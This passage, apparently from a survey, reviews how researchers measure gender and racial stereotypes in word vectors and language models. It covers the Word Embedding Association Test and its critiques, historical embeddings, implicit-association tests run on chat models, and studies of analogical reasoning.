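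Ten crowd workers rated whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The rank correlation between these ratings and the projections was 0.51, so the projections matched people's stereotypes moderately well over the whole list. Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated the projection with GloVe vectors trained on web pages. The two sets of projections had a rank correlation of 0.81, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to word2vec or Google News.

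They also ran a test that started with people's stereotypes instead of the vectors. Crowd workers suggested words that they stereotypically associated with men or women, such as *football* and *sewing*, and the researchers kept the 50 most frequent suggestions for each gender. A program that only checked whether a word was closer to *she* or *he* classified 89 per cent of them correctly, compared with 83 per cent using *woman* and *man* and 75 per cent using *female* and *male*.

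The score of any one word is much less reliable. Zhang and colleagues scored 320 professions on the Google News vectors with ten pairs of gender words, and only about a quarter of the professions leaned toward the same gender with every pair. With *she* and *he*, *surgeon* leaned male but *surgeons* leaned female. Switching to another pair of gender words changed a profession's score by more than one standard deviation 69 per cent of the time, so the disagreements are not confined to professions with scores near zero.

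Personality traits were even harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues used 58 words based on the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1974 psychological questionnaire that lists traits considered desirable in men or women, such as *assertive* and *compassionate*. With the pair *she* and *he*, they classified about two thirds of the words as the questionnaire does, but with *woman* and *man* they did little better than chance. A study that uses a single pair of gender words may therefore miss stereotypes that another pair would detect. Averaging over several gender words, as the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) does, should reduce this problem.

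More recent work has compared vectors with employment figures instead of opinions. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) used vectors trained on historical Japanese texts and pooled data on occupations from 1900 to 1998. Occupations with a larger share of women tended to have stronger female associations in the text, with a correlation of 0.364.

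## Implicit association tests run on word vectors

A single pair of gender words, such as *she* and *he*, gives unstable results, so researchers compared whole lists of words to measure stereotypes more reliably. They took the lists and the method of comparison from a psychological experiment that times how quickly people sort words.

### The human test

The psychologists Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in 1998. Participants see words one at a time and sort each by pressing one of two keys. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words, and insects share the other key with unpleasant words. In another round, the pairings are reversed. Most people sort faster with the first pairings, and researchers use the difference in speed as a measure of how strongly a person associates flowers with pleasantness. The association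 is called "implicit" because participants don't state their opinion of flowers.

The usual summary is Cohen's d, an effect size equal to the difference between the average response times (on a logarithmic scale) divided by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The test with flowers and insects had an effect size of 1.35 with 32 participants. In the same 1998 study, participants paired European American names with pleasant words more easily than they paired African American names with them, with an effect size of 1.17.

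### From response times to cosines

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced response times with cosine similarity. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) takes two sets of target words, X and Y (flowers and insects), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (pleasant and unpleasant). Each target word w gets an association score:

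s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

Here is an invented example with two words in each set:

| | love | peace | poison | filth | s(w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| tulip | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| moth | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| wasp | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

The test statistic is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum in Y, which is 0.4 − (−0.4) = 0.8. The effect size is

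d = (average score in X − average score in Y) / (standard deviation of all the scores)

or (0.2 + 0.2) / 0.224 = 1.79.

A permutation test then checks how likely the result is to arise by chance. It divides the same four words into two pairs in every possible way and recomputes the statistic each time. The six divisions give 0.8, 0.4, 0, 0, −0.4 and −0.8. Only the real division reaches 0.8, so the probability of a score this high by chance is one in six, which is not significant. The formula in the paper counts only divisions that score strictly higher than the real one, so it would give a probability of zero here. With eight words in each set there are 12,870 divisions, and whether ties count hardly matters.

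The effect size cannot exceed 2, which it reaches when all the flowers have one score and all the insects have another. Dividing every score in the example by ten, or adding 0.4 to every score, would leave d at 1.79, although the addition would make even *wasp* lean towards the pleasant words. The effect size therefore measures how cleanly the two sets separate, but not how large the gap is or which set is responsible for it.

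### Ten tests on GloVe

Caliskan and colleagues used published GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text. They looked for IATs about widely shared attitudes that came with lists of words instead of pictures, and reproduced every association they tested. The effect sizes are the same in their 2016 draft and in the version that *Science* published in April 2017. R-universe's *Replication Replication*, a page that documents a software package, reran all ten tests and obtained them again. It also prints the test statistics, and dividing these by the number of words in each target set gives the average gap in cosine:

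| Target sets | Attribute sets | People, d | Vectors, d | Gap in cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 0.090 |
| Instruments, weapons | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 0.092 |
| European American, African American names | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.051 |
| The same, names from a résumé study | pleasant, unpleasant | none | 1.50 | 0.045 |
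| The same, shorter attribute lists | pleasant, unpleasant | none | 1.28 | 0.057 |
| Male, female names | career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 0.158 |
| Mathematics, arts | male, female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.025 |
| Science, arts | male, female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 | 0.043 |
| Mental, physical disease | temporary, permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 0.084 |
| Young, old people's names | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | 0.048 |

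The gaps in the last column don't always match the effect sizes. Flowers and the résumé names both have an effect size of 1.50, but the gap for the names is half the gap for flowers. The gap between mathematics and the arts is only 0.025, though its effect size counts as large by the usual convention. The career and family test stands out for having both a large effect size and a large gap.

The table's two columns can agree on the direction of an association, but comparing their sizes is meaningless. Caliskan and colleagues warn against concluding that the vectors are more sexist than people because 1.81 is much higher than 0.72, since their "subjects" are words, not people. The human figure comes from about 39,000 participants, and its standard deviation reflects how much response times vary. The vector figure comes from 16 first names, and its standard deviation reflects how much those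 names differ from one another. The probabilities also measure different things. A significant WEAT result means that few other divisions of the same words would produce such a large gap, but it doesn't show whether the result would hold for different names or a different corpus.

Caliskan and colleagues did try a second set of vectors. With word2vec and Google News, all the tests were again significant with large effects.

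### Names on résumés

Two rows of the table use names from a field experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. In 2004 they reported answering 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50 per cent more likely to be offered an interview. In later work, Bertrand argued that implicit bias helps explain such results.

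Caliskan and colleagues dropped the names that were too rare in their corpus and found that the remaining European American names lay closer to pleasant words. They present this as additional evidence for the implicit bias explanation, and in their 2016 draft they go further and say that biases in language can replicate the discrimination. But WEAT did not test hiring decisions. It showed that the names appear near different words on the web, which would be true whether language shaped the employers' reactions or employers and web writers shared a prejudice from another source.

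The paper's more careful proposal is that researchers should treat language learning as a null hypothesis, checking whether people could have absorbed a prejudice simply by learning the language before explaining it by institutions or deliberate hostility. The draft adds that this explanation needn't be true in most cases. Testing it would require evidence about how people acquire prejudices, and word vectors can only show that the text contains the necessary information.

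### A century of American text

Historians can use word vectors to study associations from the past, whereas an IAT needs living participants. In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) used separate vectors for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, trained on American books and other historical text. They averaged the vectors for words such as *she* and *female* to get one point for women, and did the same with men's words. An occupation's gender association is its distance from the men's point minus its distance from the women's point, so a positive value means the occupation is closer to the women's point.

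In every decade, occupations with a larger share of women lay closer to words for women, but that share explained as little as 12 per cent of the variation in closeness, compared with 50 per cent for the modern Google News vectors. A given degree of closeness corresponded to roughly the same share of women in every decade. The average occupation moved closer to words for women between the 1950s and the 1990s, as women's share of these jobs rose.

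The vectors also track opinions, though more loosely. In surveys from 1977 and 1990, people rated how strongly they associated 230 adjectives with men or women. These ratings explained about a tenth of the variation in the vectors from the same decades. For stereotypes of Chinese people, Garg and colleagues used surveys of Princeton students from 1933, 1951 and 1969. The students' ratings explained 15 per cent of the variation in the vectors, and changes in the ratings between 1933 and 1969 explained 47 per cent of the changes in the vectors.

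The results are consistent with social history. The gender associations of adjectives shifted more between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the American women's movement, than between any other neighbouring decades. The adjectives most associated with Asian surnames included *barbaric*, *monstrous* and *cruel* in 1910, and *inhibited*, *passive* and *sensitive* by 1990. Adjectives about competence, such as *logical*, slowly became more associated with women after 1960, but adjectives about appearance showed no significant change.

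Individual words are less reliable. *Hysterical* was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but outside the top hundred in 1990, which fits its history as a medical label for women. But in the Google News vectors it is more strongly associated with women than *emotional* is, and Garg and colleagues caution against reading much into such rankings. Their method also cannot distinguish Black from white Americans, a major gap in an account of American bias, because it identifies ethnic groups by surname and the two groups share too many surnames. Books and newspapers from 1910 also record what got into print, which may differ from what most people thought.

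### Tracing a score to newspaper articles

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, asked which documents in a corpus produce a WEAT score. Measuring this directly, by deleting each document in turn, retraining the vectors and comparing the scores, would take far too long. It would also work poorly, because the scores from two training runs on identical text can differ by more than the effect of deleting one document.

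GloVe makes it possible to estimate an article's influence on the effect size without retraining, because each article contributes its own counts to the co-occurrence table. Brunet and colleagues subtracted an article's counts and estimated how far each test word's vector would move if its neighbours' vectors stayed fixed. They then recomputed the effect size from the shifted vectors. To check the estimates, they removed sets of articles and retrained the embedding. The estimates explained at least 98.5 per cent of the variation in the true changes.

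They applied the method to twenty years of the *New York Times*, where the association of science with men and the arts with women had an effect size of 1.14. Most articles had almost no influence on this score. Obituaries of male scientists and a list of 60 new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men, were among the articles that raised it most. "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" was among those that lowered it most. Some influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms, so they affected the score through words that appear near both the synonyms and the test words.

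Removing the 1,000 articles that contributed most to the bias, or 0.07 per cent of the total, reversed the sign of the score. Removing 10,000 articles, less than 1 per cent of the total, cut the effect size in word2vec vectors from 1.35 to 0.11, even though the researchers had used GloVe to choose the articles.

Many of the influential articles were about astronomy or contained *hers*, and *astronomy* and *hers* were the rarest words in their lists. A rare word's vector is learned from few sentences, so deleting some of them moves it a long way, and WEAT gives it the same weight as a common word. The result therefore does not mean that a thousand articles taught the vectors to associate science with men. Someone could lower a WEAT score by editing a handful of documents while leaving the association intact in most other words. The change was not purely an artefact, since the same removals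 also shifted the science and arts words along a gender direction, but that check used the same word lists.

### Frequency, word lists and geometry

In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) set out to prove that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. They consider vectors that reproduce the co-occurrence table perfectly. If *door* is equally associated with *male* and *female* in the table, its dot products with their vectors are equal. But WEAT uses cosine similarity, which also divides by the vectors' lengths, and length depends on how common a word is. Suppose *door* has length 1 and both dot products are 2. If *male* has length 4 and *female* has length 5, the cosines are 0.5 and 0.4, so *door* appears closer to *male* even though its associations in the table are equal.

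The proof shows that WEAT can report a bias where the corpus has none. The claim that WEAT "systematically overestimates" bias is stronger, because the same error could also hide a real association, and part of the error cancels when WEAT subtracts one target set from the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept that the problem often goes unnoticed with gender, where words such as *man* and *woman* are about equally common. They worry more about lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, which nobody has matched for frequency.

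They also show that a test with one word in each set always has an effect size of 2 or −2, however small the differences are. *Door* is more male than *curtain* when the gender words are *masculine* and *feminine*, but more female when they are *man* and *woman*. They describe both results as highly significant, with a probability of zero, but the probability is zero because the formula uses a strict inequality. Two target words can be divided in only two ways, so an ordinary permutation test would give a probability of one half. The example still shows that a different pair of gender words can reverse the result, as Zhang and colleagues also found with professions.

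Longer lists reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* therefore recalculated its scores for home, work and politics on random resamples of the word lists. If a result depends on two or three unusual words, it will vary widely from one resample to the next.

Another objection is that WEAT works best when unrelated words have cosines near zero, but in one common set of GloVe vectors the average cosine between random words is 0.19. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, corrected for this by subtracting the average vector and rescaling the space so that words vary equally in every direction. They ran the ten tests on GloVe, word2vec and five language models before and after the correction. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it.

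Fixed word vectors did better than that total suggests. Four of their 20 results lost significance and none gained it. The association of men's names with careers barely changed, from 1.72 to 1.63 in GloVe and from 1.89 to 1.81 in word2vec. The main test of racial names lost significance in both models, falling from 0.95 to 0.24 in GloVe, although the two tests with résumé names remained significant. The links between men and mathematics and between men and science also lost significance in word2vec.

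We have some reason to trust the corrected GloVe figures, because the correction raised the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human ratings from 0.48 to 0.59 on a standard set of word pairs. The evidence for word2vec was mixed. These GloVe vectors were trained on a much smaller corpus than the ones Caliskan and colleagues used, so the 1.41 in the original paper might hold up better. Still, the racial result now looks considerably less secure than the one about careers and families.

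### Doubts about the human test

Agreement between word vectors and the IAT is only as informative as the IAT itself. According to the summary *Science* printed with the paper, the human test has predictive value. However, the 2016 draft cites a laboratory study by Lee in which people's IAT scores did not predict how well they cooperated, and concludes that learned associations do not necessarily determine deliberate choices about how to treat others.

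Caliskan and colleagues believe their results make the IAT more credible, because such a different method finds the same associations. But the results also suggest that the IAT may partly measure familiarity with a culture's associations instead of personal dislike, since a table of word counts has no attitudes and still produces the same pattern as people do. The draft mentions that African Americans also tend to prefer European Americans on the test, though less strongly. This is what one would expect if everyone who reads the same language picks up some of the same associations.

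*Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that WEAT measures a joint effect of explicit and implicit bias, which psychologists try to keep apart, because writers state some opinions openly and reveal others only through habit. Bhatia and Walasek (2023) write that little research has examined how to predict implicit attitudes accurately from language. Eight matches in direction are a good start, but they don't show whether the vectors could predict which of two unfamiliar associations people hold more strongly.

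*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) points out that WEAT began as an indicator that text contains human-like associations, and that researchers later used it to predict bias, which needs separate evidence. More recently, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied WEAT to text embeddings of job advertisements, but treated the scores only as indirect support for tests of how chat models behaved.

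### Biased or accurate?

Caliskan and colleagues also compared word vectors with statistics on jobs and names. They scored 50 occupations by how much closer each lay to female words than to male words, and the scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each job in the United States in 2015. For 50 first names that both men and women use, the correlation with the percentage of women among people with the name was 0.84. *Replication Replication* got 0.86 for the names using different population data, but did not repeat the occupation test.

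Caliskan and colleagues call such associations "veridical", meaning true to the facts. They use "bias" to mean any prior information, so a vector that places *nurse* near *woman* is both biased and accurate.

Gender associations in word vectors also match statistics on subjects other than occupations. In *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019) trained separate vectors on English-language tweets from 99 countries and 51 American regions, collected over 100 days in 2018. In countries where words about government lay closer to women's words, women tended to have more political power, and the language measure explained 28 per cent of the variation. Among the American regions, the pay gap tended to be wider where words about threats lay closer to women's words, and the measure explained 51 per cent of the variation. The study compared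 many word lists with many statistics, so its strongest results probably overstate how well the method works. Randomly chosen word lists never explained more than 9 per cent, however, which suggests that the general pattern is real.

Word vectors can correlate highly with employment figures and still reflect stereotypes. Garg and colleagues used employment figures to predict how female each occupation should be in the Google News vectors and in crowd workers' ratings of stereotypes. The errors of the two predictions had a correlation of 0.81, whereas they would be unrelated if the vectors departed from the employment figures only through noise. Occupations that people consider more female than the figures predict therefore also tend to be more female than predicted in the vectors. Some of this could reflect who did these jobs in earlier decades, since both people and text may lag behind the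 labour market. In the historical vectors, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to words for men.

How accurately word vectors reflect the world is also a separate question from how accurately they reflect their training text. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the gender associations in word2vec vectors with those that direct co-occurrence in Wikipedia would predict. For 200 randomly chosen words, the average strength was about the same, at 0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the vectors. For 68 words from stereotyped analogies, it was 0.253 in the text and 0.450 in the vectors, and for *nurse* it rose from 0.19 to 1.05. They attribute the increase to shared neighbours. Part of it may come from how they chose the words, because Bolukbasi and colleagues had found these analogies by searching vectors for strongly gendered pairs.

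Some associations cannot be checked against facts. A census can record how many nurses are women, but no statistic measures how pleasant a name is, so the result for African American names cannot be defended as accurate. Even an accurate association with an occupation describes only a group. The fact that most nurses are women is useful to a historian measuring how work has changed, but it does not justify a recruitment program ranking a particular man lower for a nursing job.

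## Language models, where a word's vector depends on its sentence

A language model computes a new vector for *nurse* each time the word occurs, so the vector can reflect whether the sentence is about a man or a woman. But the model learns from text how much a word like *she* should change the vector, and it may learn to make only a very small change.

### How the sentence gets into the vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a fixed vector for each token in a table, adds information about the token's position, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current models are transformers, in which each layer mixes information between tokens using a calculation called attention.

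For every token, the layer multiplies the current vector by three matrices, which produces a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight of token j in the update of token i is

weight(i, j) = e^(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / (sum of e^(qᵢ·k/√d) over all tokens)

where d is the number of entries in a key. The layer multiplies each token's value by its weight, adds up the results and uses the sum to update token i's vector.

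As an invented example, in "she is a plumber" the query for *plumber* might have scaled dot products of 2, 0, 0 and 1 with the keys for *she*, *is*, *a* and *plumber*. The weights would then be 0.61, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.22, so most of the new information in the vector for *plumber* would come from *she*. With other matrices, the weight of *she* could be close to zero. Each layer does several of these calculations at once, then runs each token's vector through a small neural network.

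BERT learned its matrices by guessing hidden words from the words on both sides. GPT models learn theirs by predicting the next token from the earlier ones, so if *she* comes before *plumber*, it can affect the vector for *plumber* but not the other way around.

*Mouse* the animal and *mouse* the device can therefore have different vectors, and word order can affect the result. But the model still learns its matrices by predicting words in text, as word2vec learns its vectors. If writers use *plumber* mostly for men, the model can learn that association too. Bender and Koller's argument about form and meaning also applies to any model that learns from text alone.

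### One vector for a whole sentence

Attention produces one vector per token, but programs that search or compare documents need one vector for the whole text, called a text embedding. The simplest method is to average the token vectors. Other systems take the largest value in each dimension across the token vectors. With GPT, researchers often use the last token's vector, because only that vector can depend on all the other tokens. BERT puts a special marker at the start of every input, and the marker's vector can represent the whole text.

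*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses these pooled vectors to extend WEAT to sentences. It puts each test word into short templates with little meaning of their own, such as "This is Katie" and "There is love", and runs the usual test on the resulting vectors. These are some of its effect sizes. ELMo is a contextual model released in 2018, before BERT.

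| Test | Input | Averaged GloVe | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects and pleasantness | words | 1.50 | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| | sentences | 1.56 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| European American, African American names and pleasantness | words | 1.41 | −0.40 | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| | sentences | 0.52 | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Male, female names and career | words | 1.81 | −0.45 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
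| | sentences | 1.74 | −0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

BERT appears almost free of bias on this test, but the test may be failing. It also finds only a weak preference for flowers over insects, which any model of English should have learned. May and colleagues warn that the test can detect bias but cannot show that a model has none.

They had other reasons for doubt. Tests of mathematics and science against the arts should give similar results, since both contrast technical subjects with artistic ones. With BERT, the probability of getting such a result by chance was 0.00001 for mathematics but 0.14 for science. With GPT, it was 0.89 for mathematics and 0.0001 for science.

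May and colleagues suggest that the templates may be less neutral than they look, or that cosine similarity may not suit these models. Ono and colleagues' later correction for uneven vector spaces supports the second explanation, since it changed the significance of 18 of 50 results for language models, a larger share than for fixed vectors. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) also reports erratic results for BERT when the templates contain more context.

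Researchers responded by changing what they measured, as Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, recount. Tan and Celis used the vector of the word of interest instead of a vector for the whole sentence. Kurita and colleagues stopped comparing vectors and used BERT's predictions. They hid the subject of "he is a programmer" and compared how likely BERT was to fill the gap with *he* or *she*. A model may prefer *he* in every sentence, so they corrected each probability using a sentence with the job hidden as well:

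score = log [P(he, job shown) / P(he, job hidden)] − log [P(she, job shown) / P(she, job hidden)]

This is much like the correction for chance in PMI. CrowS-Pairs, a 2020 test set, extends the idea to pairs of sentences that differ in a few words, one more stereotypical than the other. Models tended to score the more stereotypical sentence higher.

### "She is a plumber"

Those tests measure which sentence a model gives a higher probability. Klein and colleagues instead asked what happens to the vector for a job when the sentence states the person's gender. They trained a Dutch BERT model from scratch on 508 books, about 26 million words, so that they knew exactly what text it had learned from.

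To find a gender direction, they collected up to 200 occurrences each of words such as *koning* (king) and *koningin* (queen), and trained a linear classifier to separate the male words' vectors from the female ones. By the twentieth pass through the books, the classifier was right about 92 per cent of the time on words it had not seen. Even removing the most informative number in the vectors, which gave 77 per cent accuracy by itself, made almost no difference.

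They then generated 5,148 sentences of the form "the woman is a plumber", took the vector for the job from BERT's last layer, and checked whether it fell on the male or the female side. The result was correct if it matched the gender of the sentence's subject. A job counted as stereotypically female if women held more than half of those jobs in Dutch employment figures for 2024, and as stereotypically male otherwise.

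The model got 82.5 per cent right when the subject fitted the stereotype and 43.7 per cent when it did not. Dutch also has feminine forms of many job titles, such as *directrice* beside *directeur* (director), and these made a large difference:

| Subject | Form of the job title | Fits the stereotype (%) | Goes against it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | unmarked | 93 | 40 |
| Woman | unmarked | 60 | 9 |
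| Woman | feminine ending | 97 | 83 |

Klein and colleagues conclude that context often fails to override the stereotype. Their figures support the stronger conclusion that changing the subject from a man to a woman made almost no difference to which side an unmarked title fell on. For stereotypically male jobs, 93 per cent of unmarked titles fell on the male side when the subject was a man, and 91 per cent did when the subject was a woman. For stereotypically female jobs, the figure was 40 per cent with either subject. A table of fixed vectors would have produced nearly the same results.

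They also argue that stereotypes matter more in sentences about men, where accuracy falls by 53 points, compared with 32 for women. But the figure for women includes the feminine titles. With unmarked titles only, accuracy for women falls by 51 points, almost as much as for men.

Stereotypes about jobs only partly explain the male default. Some of it comes from Dutch grammar, because unmarked titles are historically masculine and writers who mean a woman can often use the feminine form instead. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, describe a similar problem in Spanish and French, where even words for objects have a grammatical gender. The Spanish word for *moon* is feminine, and writers also associate the moon with femininity, so it is hard to separate grammar from social association in the word's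 vector.

The test also counts only which side of zero a vector falls on, so *she* could have moved the vector for *plumber* without moving it across zero. The zero point is uncertain too, because Klein and colleagues dropped a constant that the classifier had used to place its boundary. The model may also keep the subject's gender in the vector for *she*, where a program could still find it. Studies from 2018 do suggest that stereotypes affected how systems performed, since programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to made more mistakes when the right answer went against a stereotype.

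The original English BERT was trained on more than a hundred times as much text, and current language models on far more. The Dutch result therefore shows that computing a word's vector from its sentence does not guarantee that the vector reflects the sentence's meaning, but it does not show that current models misinterpret "she is a plumber".

### Models that pass direct tests of bias

Companies usually keep the internal vectors of their best models private, so researchers must judge the models by their answers. Companies also train these models on human feedback to avoid offensive answers, and the models do well on questions openly about prejudice. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, gave GPT-4 questions that could not be answered without assuming a stereotype, and it chose "not enough info" 98 per cent of the time.

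Bai and colleagues then adapted the Implicit Association Test. They gave a model a shuffled list of words and told it to write one of two group names, such as *girl* or *boy*, after each. In one answer, GPT-4 gave *boy* to five of the seven science words and *girl* to five of the seven humanities words. The score adds the two stereotypical shares and subtracts 1:

5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A score of 1 means that every word followed the stereotype, and a score of 0 means no overall tendency. In another answer, GPT-4 wrote *white* after all eight pleasant words and *black* after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1. Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and found biased associations for 19. The associations were strongest for race, and larger models tended to have higher scores.

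The test may make a weak tendency look strong. The model has to choose a name for every word, so it can reach the maximum score even if it favours the same name only slightly each time. Its earlier choices are also part of its input as it works through the list, so it may continue a pattern. Bai and colleagues caution against comparing the scores with people's, and they do not claim that the models have unconscious attitudes.

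The researchers also asked the models to make decisions, to see whether the associations matter. In one test, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. The models made biased decisions for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though these biases were weaker than the associations. GPT-4 was less biased when asked about one person at a time. When asked whether female students should study science, its answer was yes 91 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the humanities.

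A one-point rise in GPT-4's association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. WEAT scores from OpenAI's text embeddings predicted the decisions less well. But the association test had an advantage over the embeddings because GPT-4 did it in the same prompt as the decision task, so its word choices could have directly influenced its decisions.

Later studies found similar associations. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a study of medical uses, reports an average score of 0.38 over 12,000 runs, again with higher scores for larger models. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found no bias in models' answers to direct questions, but in the association test the models mostly paired negative words with *transgender* and positive words with *cisgender*.

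The most informative replication comes from Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*. They repeated 15 of the tests with and without reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The average scores were:

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
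| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Meta's Llama 3.3 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the clearest because it comes from one model tested both ways. OpenAI's figures come from two different models, which may differ in more than reasoning. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may score differently.

Apsel and Jones also tested words with no connection to social groups. *Cause* is a neutral word, but people often write it near words such as *damage*, while *restore* tends to appear near pleasant words. The models linked words like *cause* with bad things and words like *restore* with good things, and reasoning did not reduce this. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning gives some models a chance to apply the values from their later training, because a general weakening of associations learned from text should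 have affected these tests as well as the ones about social groups.

That training can also increase implicit bias. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found this effect in *Aligned but Blind*, and they attribute it to models becoming less aware of race. A model that does not recognize that *black* and *white* could refer to people is less likely to avoid biased associations with those words.

Models also differ in whether they can identify bias in their own answers. GPT-4 largely failed to do so when Bai and colleagues asked it to check. But *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT immediately identified the bias in its associations when asked, "Could you be wrong?"

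### Analogies without the offset method

Current language models can solve word analogies that vector arithmetic could not. On opposites, for example, the six models that Liu and colleagues tested agreed almost perfectly with people. Across all relations, people rated five of the six models' answers slightly higher than human answers. The largest difference was 0.18 on a seven-point scale, for GPT-5-mini. It came mostly from weak answers that a few people gave, and it disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers.

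Word analogies are common on the internet, so researchers testing whether models could reason by analogy used less familiar problems. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 puzzles such as "if a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to?" (the answer is *i j k m*). GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 students on most types of problem. It also did well on grids of digits with one missing entry and on judging which of two stories was more like a third.

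Damian Hodel and Jevin West replied in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 might be reproducing its training data, and tested the model on modified puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made a broader set of changes. They reordered the alphabet, or replaced it with symbols, and showed the new order to people and models. On the simplest letter puzzles, people got 75 per cent right across all the alphabets, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-3 and 45 per cent for GPT-4. People did about equally well with each alphabet, while the models did much worse with the altered ones.

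The digit grids gave a similar result. Moving the blank away from the bottom right corner cut GPT-4's accuracy from 81 to 48 per cent, while people scored 72 per cent on the original grids and 77 per cent on the altered ones. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to GPT-4's accuracy or to people's. Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that in the original study's story problems, GPT-4 had chosen the right story 16 times out of 18 when it came first, but only 11 times when it came second.

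In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) answered that the scrambled alphabets test counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to look up the positions, it did about as well as people.

This shows that GPT-4 could find the rule, but difficulty with counting may not fully explain its earlier failures. Lewis and Mitchell had found that the models could usually name the next letter in a scrambled alphabet. Webb and colleagues also told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code could explain its steps, so part of the improvement may have come from reasoning at length.

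The best newer models have no such difficulty. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five of them 1,200 scrambled-alphabet problems each. Half the problems used neighbouring letters, and the other half used letters two places apart:

| Model | Neighbouring letters (%) | Two places apart (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2 | 97.3 |
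| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

Four of the five models scored higher on the harder half than people had in Webb and colleagues' study (51.5 per cent). GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's newest model. Long and colleagues used a single scrambled alphabet, and the problems were already public, so the models may score somewhat lower on new ones. Still, some language models can now solve problems that use a scrambled alphabet.

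Puzzles with coloured grids are a harder test. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) notes that reasoning models already beat people on one well-known set of these puzzles, but asks whether the models use the intended ideas or shortcuts that happen to work.

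To test each rule on many grids, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, made 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5 per cent of the grids on average, but every model solved all ten grids for fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles. The models did well at finding the centre and badly at counting and ordering. Mondorf and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, most of them fairly small, so the strongest current systems may do much better.

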